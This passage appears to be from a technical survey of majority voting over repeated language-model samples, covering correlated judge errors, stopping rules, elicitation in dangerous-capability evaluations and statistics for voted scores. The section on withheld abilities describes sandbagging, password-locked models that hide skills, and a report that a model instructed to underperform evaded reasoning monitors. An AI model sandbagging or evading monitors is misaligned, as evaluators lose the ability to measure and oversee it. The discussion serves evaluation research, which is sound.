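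Komiyama and colleagues found that adding a weaker model can raise the limit of majority voting on AIME 2025. They estimated the limit at 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B, 73.0% for the weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, and 93.3% for a mixture of the two, which is one more problem out of 30 than GPT-OSS-20B alone. To choose the proportions, they worked out which mixtures give the correct answer the most votes on each question, then searched for a mixture that does so on as many questions as possible. This requires an answer key, and weights fitted to one set of questions may not suit another.

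Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula for the effective number of samples then gives

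9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.18 votes,

and at that correlation even an unlimited panel would be worth only about 2.6. The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets it scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below the best member. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those.

Using models from different suppliers did little to help. The most correlated pair, at 0.603, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different suppliers. Better weighting also did little to help. Kohli simulated a panel whose members erred independently, and it scored about 94%. The best stable weighting method closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels on any dataset.

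An effective number of two votes doesn't prove that voting is useless, though. Errors correlate across items partly because some items are harder than others, even when the samples are independent draws from one model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, Bay and Yearick calculated a correlation of 0.47, which caps the effective number at 2.1, yet voting raised that model's accuracy by ten points. Kohli did control for difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap, but items can be hard for models even when people agree on them. The direct comparison with the best judge is stronger evidence than the effective number. Even there, the panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points, which helps anyone who lacks the labelled data to identify the best judge.

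*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. It also gives some support for mixing models. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24.

### Stopping once the leader is clear

Adaptive stopping saves compute on questions where the vote settles early. After every sample, Komiyama and colleagues update their estimate of the probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. They stop sampling when the evidence passes a set threshold or the budget runs out.

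For example, if there are two possible answers and every success rate is equally likely beforehand, the leader has a 94% probability of being the true mode after a 3–0 vote, but only 66% after 3–2. The rule would stop much sooner in the first case.

Komiyama and colleagues' stopping rule does not raise the limit on majority voting's accuracy. They prove that, as the required evidence and the maximum number of samples grow, the rule returns the model's most common answer, just as a plain vote does. If that answer is wrong, the rule still returns it, but with fewer samples.

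The savings vary with the rule and the task. Iwase and colleagues tested Adaptive Consistency, which also stops when the leading answer looks secure. It needed 21% of the plain vote's tokens to get 99% of the gain for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, and 29% for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad. In two of 12 settings it never reached 99%. Another rule, which stops only when a block of consecutive samples all agree, often saved nothing when wrong answers were diverse, because such a block may never occur.

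Some systems combine stopping with filtering. Fu and colleagues draw 16 complete chains to set a confidence threshold, cut off later chains whose confidence falls below it, and stop once the leading answer holds a large enough share of the weighted vote. This reduced the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%. Cutting chains off also changes which answers are counted, so it can change the limit, and it carries the same risk of discarding correct answers as filtering afterwards. The switch that Yang and colleagues built for small models skipped the vote on 45–99% of questions.

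## What a voted score says about a model's capability

Whether a single-sample score or a voted score better describes a model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. GPT-OSS-20B scores 74.4% on AIME 2025 with a single sample and an estimated 90% with voting. The single-sample score is a better guide to what ordinary users will see, because most people ask once. The voted score is useful mainly in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, where a developer wants to know what a person could get out of a model by trying hard.

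### The argument for voting as elicitation

Google DeepMind's definition of capability elicitation comes from Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It means finding the score that represents everything a user could probably get from the model with an amount of post-training enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Their examples of enhancement are fine-tuning, prompting and more inference-time compute, which is computation spent on answering and not on training. Voting is one way to spend it. The argument for reporting a voted score then goes as follows:

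1. An evaluation should come close to what a determined user could obtain from the model.
2. A determined user can ask the same question many times and keep the most common answer, without knowing which answer is correct.
3. The voted score therefore measures something users can reach, and a lower single-sample score understates it.

Shah and colleagues focus on what a determined user could get out of a model because people keep finding ways to get more out of models after release. On one cybersecurity benchmark, tool use, chain-of-thought prompting and other techniques raised performance by up to 20 times. A developer who tested a model only lightly may learn too late that it needed stronger safeguards.

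Company policies can set the same aim. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls for elicitation resources that match those of the actors in each threat scenario. The assessors rated it at 75% on this point and wanted more detail on the resources assumed.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* compares the labour and skill of a test team with those of the adversary it stands in for. The test is adequate if the team is more capable than the adversary. Majority voting takes very little labour or skill. Anyone who can write a short script and pay for 32 answers can do it, so a test team that never tries it may fall short of even a modestly capable adversary.

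Nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. Shah and colleagues point out that there will always be some further way to raise a score. They think it would be too conservative, and a poor use of effort, for a developer to try harder than any likely adversary would.

### The model or the compute

The gain from voting depends on the model as well as on compute. A vote over 64 samples uses 64 times as much compute as one answer, but it wouldn't help a model that guesses at random. Apart from artefacts such as a preference for one letter in multiple-choice questions, a vote over unlimited samples can beat a single sample only if the correct answer is already the model's most common one on enough questions.

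*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, and a prompt that supplies the capability itself doesn't count as reasonable. To test whether a model can translate French words, for example, an evaluator may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. The definition covers prompts, but it extends naturally to voting, because counting a model's answers doesn't supply the capability, though using a reward model or a second language model to choose among them might.

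Single-sample scores also depend on compute. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that scores on the coding benchmark FrontierCode Diamond rose from roughly 11.5% at low reasoning effort to 30.9% at the maximum. A model can use more compute on a question either by reasoning for longer or by generating more chains of reasoning. The objection that voting uses extra compute is therefore better met by comparing models at equal compute than by leaving voting out.

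OpenAI sells versions of its models that use parallel compute, so it has had to decide whether the same weights need a second evaluation when run that way. The GPT-5 system card describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. OpenAI treated the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for the Pro version and did not rerun the tests, except in biology, where the model was close to the threshold for High capability and parallel compute could raise scores further. It took a similar approach with GPT-5.5 Pro. The Pro setting need not be a majority vote, but majority voting raises the same question about evaluation.

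A 2026 post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (SOTA means state of the art), objected that GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card. A later addition to the post said that the Pro versions are probably the ordinary models with extra machinery around them. The post still maintained that the best available system, the model plus its parallel compute, is meaningfully more capable in areas that matter for catastrophic risk.

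The proxy is reasonable for a model far below a threshold, where a few more points would not take it past the threshold. It can fail close to a threshold, because parallel sampling has added anywhere from nothing to more than 15 points in the voting experiments. OpenAI's exception for biology follows this logic. Applying it requires measuring roughly how large the gain usually is on that kind of task.

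### Users who can check an answer

The argument for voting holds only if users can't tell good answers from bad ones, and on many tasks they can. For example, someone trying to break into a program can run each attempt and see whether it works, so coverage is the relevant figure and a voted score would understate the risk.

In its *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) chose metrics according to whether answers could be checked before submission. It tested o1, its first line of reasoning models, on questions from its own interviews for research engineers. For 97 multiple-choice questions, it reported cons@32, a vote over 32 samples. For 18 coding problems, it reported pass@128, because the problems come with unit tests and a candidate could submit only the responses that pass. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, also uses tests, but the model doesn't see them, just as an engineer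 wouldn't know them ahead of time. OpenAI therefore kept pass@1 as its main metric for that benchmark, with five tries per issue.

How much checking answers helps depends on why a model fails. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes SRE-Bench, on which a model has to work out how a program functions without its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol were equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved 96% within four independent attempts. Many of its failures must therefore be on tasks that it rarely or never solves, and neither a verifier nor a vote helps much with those.

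OpenAI makes a similar assumption about attackers when it tests jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. In one test, the attacker gets n attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A majority vote would make no sense here because the attacker needs only one success.

Most real users fall between having a free, exact verifier and having none. Someone who must test each answer in an experiment can make only a few attempts, and an intruder's first failed attempt may alert the target. For such users, coverage over 128 samples overstates what they could do, and the voted score may be the closer estimate.

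### Open questions and human experts

Majority voting requires a way to count matching answers. This is easy on a multiple-choice test, where the test writer has supplied a short list of options that includes the correct one. A person with a practical problem has no such list, and two long sets of instructions sampled from a model almost never match word for word. To take a vote, that person would need another way to decide which instructions give the same advice.

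A voted multiple-choice score can overstate what a user could obtain. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that using such a test assumes its scores correlate highly with the knowledge a model can convey. For o1, OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into short-answer questions, which it described as harder and more realistic.

The human baseline needs the same care, because people also score higher when their answers are pooled. On those 108 questions, the consensus of 19 scientists with doctorates scored 57%, compared with 42% for the median scientist.

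A later test shows why the choice of baseline matters. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reports results on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Every model shown except o3-mini scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the expert consensus score. A comparison of laboratories by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, lists OpenAI's multiple-choice biology results from this period as consensus@32, a vote over 32 samples. Such a vote is more like the consensus of several experts than the answer of one expert working alone, and by that standard the models fell short of the experts.

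### When one sample is the better estimate

When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, voting discards the correct answers it sometimes gives. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model the same two-option question, which it answers correctly 30% of the time. If each person asks once, about 300 get the correct answer. If each takes the majority answer from 25 samples, about 17 do. An evaluator worried about how many people could obtain dangerous information would learn more from the single-sample score.

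An answer that is right 30% of the time is of limited use to someone who can't tell when it is right. Voting helps more on tasks with many steps. If a task has ten independent steps with two options each and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task 35% of the time. With a vote of five at every step, each step succeeds 99.1% of the time and the whole task 92% of the time. Voting over complete runs can't raise the success rate as easily, which fits the small gains for agents in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*.

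A user can take a single answer or a majority vote, so the single-sample score and the voted score are both lower bounds on what the model can provide, and the higher one is the tighter bound. The evaluator should choose between the two methods on a separate set of questions, because otherwise the higher score will partly reflect luck.

As a lower bound, a voted score can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards if it scores at least 50% on a test. If the model scores 40% with one sample and 55% with a vote, the voted score shows that it needs the safeguards, even though the single-sample score was below the threshold. If it scores 30% with one sample and 40% with a vote, a user might still get it past 50% by adding a verifier or fine-tuning it.

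Redwood Research defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in use. A developer needs such a bound to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. OpenAI calls its o3 results a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or other software around the model could bring out more capability. To get from a lower bound to an upper one, a developer has to add a safety margin, and the vote doesn't indicate how large that margin should be.

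### How laboratories report repeated samples

OpenAI has used voting, coverage and plain averages for different evaluations of its models:

| Model | Evaluation | Metric | Can the user check an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Multiple-choice interview questions | cons@32 | No |
| o1 | Interview coding problems | pass@128 | Yes, with the tests supplied |
| o1 | SWE-bench Verified | pass@1 | Not with the official tests |
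| o3 | Multiple-choice biology questions | cons@32 | No |
| o3 | Hacking challenges | pass@12 | Yes, success reveals a hidden text |
| GPT-6 Astra | SRE-Bench | pass@1 and pass@4 | The best of four runs counts |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench | Progress over five attempts | Yes, a program confirms each stage |

On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, a model gets credit for every attack stage it reaches in any of its five attempts. This scoring is even more lenient than ordinary coverage because different attempts can contribute different stages. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that exposure to older flaws during training may have inflated the result.

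The Future of Life Institute's comparison of laboratories found that Anthropic reported pass@30 for its hacking challenges and pass@5 for one set of long-form virology questions. It found no mention of parallel sampling or tools in the evaluations of Google DeepMind and Meta, and no tests at all from DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic's June 2026 system card by default reports an average over five trials at maximum reasoning effort. Averaging makes the estimate of single-sample accuracy more precise but doesn't raise it.

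These differences make comparisons between companies unreliable. A model that solves a hacking challenge in 5% of its attempts has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Two equally capable models would therefore look very different under OpenAI's and Anthropic's metrics.

Even on the same benchmark, comparing two models can mislead if they had different numbers of attempts. On SRE-Bench, Astra leads Sol by 32.1 points when each has one attempt and by 30.5 points when each has four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would give a lead of 43.3 points, while comparing Astra's one-attempt score with Sol's four-attempt score would give 19.3.

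A voted score can be a legitimate measure of one model but misleading when compared with another model's single-answer score. Such a comparison can reverse the models' ranking, as it did for the middle-sized and largest Minerva models on MATH. Critics objected to comparisons of this kind after Google presented Gemini Ultra's MMLU result in 2023, and again after xAI launched Grok 3 in 2025.

### Abilities that a model withholds

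Redwood Research separates two purposes of elicitation. One is to bound what a skilled person could get from a model, and voting can help with this. The other is to bound what the model itself might do if it behaves differently in use than it did in the test. The main worry there is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its real ability.

Majority voting can recover the correct answer from a sandbagging model only if the model doesn't sandbag in every sample. A model that could answer a question correctly 80% of the time, but deliberately answers wrongly in 30% of its samples, still gives the correct answer in 56% of them, which is enough to win a large vote. If it deliberately answers wrongly in 90% of samples, the correct answer's share falls to 8%, which can win only if the wrong answers are spread thinly, for example over 20 alternatives at 4.5% each. If it does so in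 every sample, the correct answer never appears and can't win.

Greenblatt and colleagues built models with this kind of hidden ability to test how well fine-tuning brings it out. They trained each model to give strong answers when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. To the extent that the imitation succeeded, an evaluator without the password would get the weaker model's most common answers from a majority vote, even with thousands of samples.

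Fine-tuning worked much better, because it changes the answer distribution. On code, mathematics and explanations of programming errors, a single high-quality demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because the answer to a multiple-choice question contains little information. Poor demonstrations were less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B, an early open-weight model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below what they could do with the password.

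They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts and a signal of whether each was correct. In one method, they took one answer to each of 640 problems, kept the best 64, trained the model on those, and repeated. If the locked model is right 2% of the time, about 13 of the 640 answers are correct. All 13 are among the 64 kept, so 20% of the training set is correct, ten times the original rate. Majority voting over the same model's answers would have discarded most of those correct answers.

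This process needs some initial successes. It recovered most of the hidden ability on code and on explanations of errors. Results were worse on mathematics, where the weak model was so poor that the locked model rarely produced a good solution to learn from.

These models date from 2024, and the setup may make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. The hidden skill had been trained in deliberately and was easy to recover, but a naturally hidden one might be harder. In a small experiment, models that had learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, used a more resistant lock. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on code generation.

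Fine-tuning has weaknesses that voting lacks. It may teach a model a new skill, in which case a high score doesn't show what the model could do before. Voting can't teach a new skill because it leaves the weights unchanged. Redwood Research also notes that a model might hold back on one strategically important task that is missing from the training examples. If ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, good performance on nine is little evidence of how well the model can do the tenth. Human demonstrations can also be inadequate if the model's best strategies differ from people's.

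Evaluators can fine-tune a model first and then vote over its answers, and *The Elicitation Game* reports that combinations of techniques tended to work better. According to the Future of Life Institute, however, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported fine-tuning on specific tasks or fields in the evaluations it compared. Both did test versions of their models without the usual safety training. Leaving out that training removes many refusals but may not remove targeted sandbagging.

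Deliberate underperformance has since become harder to rule out. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in an evaluation, could do so undetected by monitors that read its reasoning. This is evidence that the model can do this, not that it does so without being instructed to. A low voted score from a model with this ability is weak evidence that it lacks a skill.

### Reinforcement learning and the gain from voting

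Modern reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If this training mostly makes a model give its most common answer more often, its single-sample accuracy should move towards the voted score it had before training, and voting should then add less.

If training moved all of the small Llama model's probability on each MATH-500 problem to the answer that was already most common, its single-sample score would rise from about 27% to the voted score of 45%. The voted score would stay the same, and coverage would fall from 88% to 45%.

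When they have no answer key, some researchers train a model by sampling several answers to each problem and rewarding agreement with the most common one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the errors in this method into two kinds. A vote over few samples may miss the model's true mode, or the mode may itself be wrong. The paper shows that collecting more training pairs need not remove the effect of wrong modes. This training can therefore reinforce the vote's stable mistakes as well as its correct answers.

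Training on real answer keys doesn't have this limitation, and its measured effects vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B that resemble the idealised case. Single-sample accuracy rose by 2.1 points and coverage over 4 to 16 attempts rose by about 4.8 points, but coverage over 64 attempts fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The report concludes that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, and lets it solve essentially no new ones. The fall in coverage is weak evidence for such a general claim, because on a benchmark of 30 problems it would be a single problem.

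*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) found the opposite. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed its starting point on a set of programming problems by about 10% at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024. Correct programs are hard to guess, so these gains are more convincing than similar gains on a mathematics test with numerical answers. The starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, which may partly explain the difference from the Qwen3 result.

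Coverage doesn't show how voted accuracy changes, because a model may gain or lose rare successes without any change in its most common answers. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured voted accuracy directly, using 2,048 or 4,096 samples per problem. With that many samples, the score should be close to its limit except on questions where the leading answers are nearly tied. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored between 7.0% and 69.8% on five benchmarks. Training with MaxRL, the paper's method, raised its voted accuracy on all five, and raised it more than training with GRPO, a widely used alternative.

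With votes this large, it is unlikely that training only made the vote settle with fewer samples. On some problems, the most common answer must have changed from wrong to correct. So the earlier voted score does not limit what reinforcement learning can reach, at least for this small model.

Training can also target the vote directly. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) works out how much weight each question should then get. It approximates a majority as at least m correct answers among N samples, for which the weight is

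w = m · C(N, m) · p^m · (1 − p)^(N − m) / Σ C(N, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(N − i), summed over i from m to N.

The denominator is the chance that the vote succeeds. The weight is the percentage by which that chance rises when p rises by 1% of its value. For three correct answers out of five, the formula and its counterpart for coverage give these weights:

| Chance of a correct answer | Ordinary training | Training for pass@5 | Training for a majority of five |
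|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.80 | 2.84 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.16 | 1.88 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.22 |

Training for coverage gives almost no weight to a question that the model gets right half of the time, because five attempts will almost certainly include a success. The same question gets a high weight in training for the vote, since the majority answer could be right or wrong. In an experiment with four samples per vote, *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training for the vote seemed to improve both the voted score and the average accuracy of single answers on the training problems.

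A shrinking gain from voting can mean that training has taught the model to get right in a single answer what it previously got right only by voting. Reasoning models can still gain from voting, as GPT-OSS-20B does by 15.6 points on AIME 2025. Two models with the same voted score may differ greatly in how accurate their single answers are.

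## Choosing samples, questions and metrics for an evaluation

An evaluator can calculate single-sample accuracy, maj@k and coverage from one log of repeated answers, as long as it records which answers agreed as well as which were correct. How far the results apply beyond the test depends mostly on the number of questions, not on the number of answers to each.

### Estimating maj@k from a larger log

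The simplest way to measure maj@9 is to draw nine answers per question and count the votes once. The subset method from the cyclist example is more precise. It draws more answers, such as 64, and averages the result of the vote over every group of nine. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) prove in *Which Answers Agree?* that this average is unbiased if the answers are independent draws under fixed settings, and that it varies no more than a vote on one random group.

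In that example, eight answers contained the correct 25 three times, 40 twice, and three other wrong answers once each. The estimate of 25/56 for maj@3 comes from sorting the 56 possible groups of three:

| Group of three | Number of groups | Credit per group | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two correct | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| One correct, two different wrong answers | 27 | 1/3 | 9 |
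| One correct, 40 twice | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| None correct | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to 25, so the estimate is about 45%. Drawing the three answers with replacement, so that the same sample can be counted more than once, would give 42%.

A large log contains too many groups to list, since there are 27.5 billion ways to choose nine answers from 64. Gui and colleagues instead use only the number of times each answer occurs. They fix the number of correct votes, r, then go through the wrong answers one at a time and count the ways to fill the remaining places without giving any wrong answer more than r votes. If t wrong answers tie with the correct one, they give the group a credit of 1/(t + 1). This exact count was faster than sampling 2,000 random groups in 14 of 15 tests, and the sampled estimates had a typical error of 0.2 to 0.6 points.

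The log should hold several times as many answers per question as the largest vote of interest. A log of 64 answers contains only seven separate groups of nine, so the many groups that can be drawn from it overlap heavily. It contains only one group of 64, so averaging over groups can't make the maj@64 estimate more precise.

A large vote may not improve accuracy enough to justify the extra compute. Gui and colleagues calculated the gain from raising the vote from 9 to 17 samples for four configurations of recent reasoning models on SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy rose by only 0.19 to 0.56 points, while compute almost doubled.

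### Rules for counting the votes

Two evaluators can get different values of maj@k from the same log if they treat ties differently. Breaking ties at random is a good default, because it gives a uniform guesser the same expected score at every k.

Scorio, a package for scoring repeated samples, defines maj@k differently, as the chance that more than half of k samples are correct. Its documentation describes this as a proxy for use when only correctness labels are available. The documentation's example has two questions with five samples each, of which three are correct for one question and four for the other. The average score is 0.70 at k = 1, 0.45 at k = 2 and 0.85 at k = 3. It drops at k = 2 because a 1–1 split counts as a failure. With random tie-breaking, it would stay at 0.70.

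Gui and colleagues found that, across 104 combinations of model and task, the plurality score with nine votes was higher than the strict-majority score by a median of 5.8 points. Voted scores reported under the same name in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Invalid outputs can matter even more. Vicuna-13B, an early open-weight model, often failed to give a usable answer on Snarks, a two-option test of recognising sarcasm. The same log of its outputs supports four very different scores:

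| Scoring rule | Score |
|---|---|
| One output | 28.2% |
| Vote of nine, invalid outputs do not vote | 68.3% |
| Vote of nine, invalid outputs count as one shared wrong answer | 19.2% |
| More than half of nine outputs correct | 15.5% |

Much of the apparent 40-point gain from voting under the rule in the second row comes from ignoring invalid outputs. An evaluator can check this by also reporting single-sample accuracy among valid outputs. On SuperGPQA and GPQA Diamond, where invalid outputs were rare, the choice between the two voting rules changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

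Before counting votes, a program has to decide which answers are the same. On one MATH problem, four correct outputs gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, but the parser Gui and colleagues used counted these as different answers, which split the correct vote. Using the answer key to merge all correct forms raised that model's voted score on MATH-500 by 0.84 points, and the scores on two other logs by at most 0.06 points. A real user has no answer key, so the merging rule has to work without one and merge equivalent wrong answers too.

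Finding the final answer in the text mattered far more than merging equivalent forms. For the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a rule that accepted only the last boxed expression found no usable answer in 36.5% of outputs. Majority voting scored 37.4% with this rule and 54.9% with the parser.

### What an incomplete log can still show

Many published logs record only whether each output was correct. This is enough to compute single-sample accuracy and pass@k, but usually not maj@k. Gui and colleagues give the example of a question with 20 valid outputs, 8 of them correct. A majority vote over nine of those outputs is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong outputs all give the same answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all give different answers.

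These two cases give the lowest and highest possible values, because merging two wrong answers can only raise the number of votes the correct answer has to beat, and splitting a wrong answer can only lower it. When the number of options is limited, some splits are impossible, and the value is highest when the errors are spread as evenly as the options allow.

On SuperGPQA, correctness labels alone left the benchmark's voted score uncertain by 16 to 33 points, depending on the model. Adding each question's number of invalid outputs reduced this to 11 to 21 points, and also adding its number of options reduced it to 8 to 14.

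To test whether 17 votes beat 9, Gui and colleagues calculate the gain for each possible arrangement of the wrong outputs. Subtracting separate ranges for 9 and 17 votes can give an unnecessarily wide range, because the extremes may require different arrangements of the same outputs. Their method narrowed the range of the average gain on SuperGPQA by about 78%, but the range still included zero for all four models. The true gains were so small that their direction could be determined only from the full answer counts.

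### More questions or more samples

When an evaluator estimates average accuracy, n answers to one question are worth only n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, the effective number of samples introduced earlier. The correlation ρ depends on how much success rates vary between questions. If p is the success rate on a question and s is its average over the benchmark,

ρ = variance of p / [s(1 − s)].

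It is 0 if the model has the same success rate on every question, and 1 if it always gets each question right or always gets it wrong. The effective number of samples can never exceed 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick estimated ρ from the logs that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, with up to 10,000 answers per problem:

| Model and benchmark | Single-sample accuracy | ρ | 95% interval for ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
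| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 77% | 0.47 | 0.40–0.54 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 93% | 0.41 | 0.24–0.54 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 27% | 0.48 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, MATH | 48% | 0.61 | 0.54–0.66 |

At these values, 10,000 answers to a question are worth only about two independent ones. The models are old, so an evaluator should estimate ρ again for a new model and benchmark. Two answers per question are enough for a rough estimate. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.8 and 0.3, the model is right 60% of the time, and both answers are right on 42% of the questions. The variance of p is then 0.42 − 0.60² = 0.06, and ρ is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25.

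The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed number of answers among questions. With M questions and n answers to each, the squared standard error of average accuracy is

s(1 − s)/M · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

Extra answers shrink only the part with n in it, while extra questions shrink the whole expression. Suppose that accuracy is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5. An evaluator can afford 1,000 answers. Asking 1,000 questions once gives √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points. Asking 100 questions ten times gives √(0.25/100 · 0.55), or 3.7 points:

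| Questions | Answers to each | Standard error for similar questions | Standard error for these questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 | 50 | 8.0 points | 1.1 points |

The third column applies to claims about a wider population of questions, such as "this model solves half of all problems of this kind", and assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of that population. The last column applies to claims about the exact questions on the test. For those claims, only the randomness of the model's answers matters, and all four designs collect the same number of answers. The two kinds of claim are often confused, and *New Report*, which introduces statistical guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, warns that common methods may conflate different notions of performance.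 For the wider claim, NIST recommends a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each question, which it tested with 22 models on three benchmarks.

Bay and Yearick's advice to add problems instead of samples is meant for estimating average accuracy. It doesn't cover how large a vote should be, and a design with one answer per question can't measure voting. But a voted score also needs many questions. In a very large vote, every question scores either 0 or 1, so a voted score of 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points as an estimate for the wider population of questions, and more samples per question can't reduce it. By comparison, average accuracy with ten answers per question has a standard error of 3.7 points.

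### Error bars near 0% and 100%

Evaluators often calculate error bars by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets at random from the existing data and measuring how much the score varies. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI resamples the model's attempts at each problem, but warns that this leaves out some of the variation between problems and can make intervals too narrow, especially when a problem's success rate is near 0% or 100% and attempts are few.

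If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it will get five out of five attempts right on about 59% of the questions. Resampling those five attempts always gives five correct answers, so it shows no uncertainty in the success rate. To make a claim about similar questions, the evaluator should resample whole questions, each with all of its answers. If the vote is right on every question, this also gives an error bar of zero, but an exact binomial calculation still works. For 198 correct votes out of 198, it gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1.5% on the error rate for similar questions.

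*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) proposes a Bayesian alternative for estimating success rates. Before testing, the method treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely on each question. After c correct answers in N trials, the estimated success rate is (c + 1)/(N + 2), and its uncertainty is never zero. If all models have the same number of trials, the method ranks them in the same order as average accuracy.

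The estimate can be too low on a saturated benchmark. If a model gets all 30 questions right five times each, the formula gives an average of 6/7, or 86%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The 95% interval is about 81% to 90%, which is implausibly low after 150 correct answers in a row. This happens because the formula starts by assuming an expected success rate of one half for every question. More trials reduce the influence of this assumption, and with 80 correct trials per question the estimate would be 98.8%. Hariri and colleagues also allow other starting assumptions, such as ones based on results from an earlier version of the model.

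They advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap, which is a cautious rule. If both scores have a standard error of 1.6 points, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores differ by 6.3 points, but the direct test they also provide requires a difference of only 4.4 points.

On the 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament, the method's ranking of 11 models settled after an average of 44 trials per question, compared with about 70 for rankings by pass@k. The comparison favours the method, because the reference ranking was based on average accuracy over 80 trials. Pass@k measures something else, so its ranking can differ from the reference even with unlimited data. The method also doesn't provide an interval for maj@k, which depends on how often each wrong answer occurs.

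### Choosing the best of several noisy results

Reporting only the best of several settings inflates scores, even when they are well above the guessing baseline. Suppose an evaluator tries ten temperatures that all have the same true accuracy, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the ten scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average. Sampling four times as many answers per question would halve both the error and the bias.

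Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured a related bias. They ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks and estimated how accurate a system would be if it sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. Picking the model with the best observed average on each question gave 89.4%, which fell to 88.8% after they corrected for the bias. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the correction was larger, from 53.6% to 49.1%. The correction is itself uncertain, because the bias follows a predictable curve only from about 50 runs per question, and they had ten.

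Picking a model separately for each question gives chance many more opportunities to bias the result than picking one temperature for a whole benchmark. In the second case, choosing the temperature on some questions and measuring performance on others removes the bias. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), a paper on simulating social behaviour with language models, notes that trying few settings can understate performance by missing the best one, while running each setting only a few times makes the best one look too good. It therefore recommends reporting both the number of settings and the number of runs behind each result.

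### Running a pilot

A pilot can show whether voting is useful before the evaluator pays for a full run. The number of pilot questions and samples depends on the budget, but 100 questions with 64 answers each would be enough for a first look:

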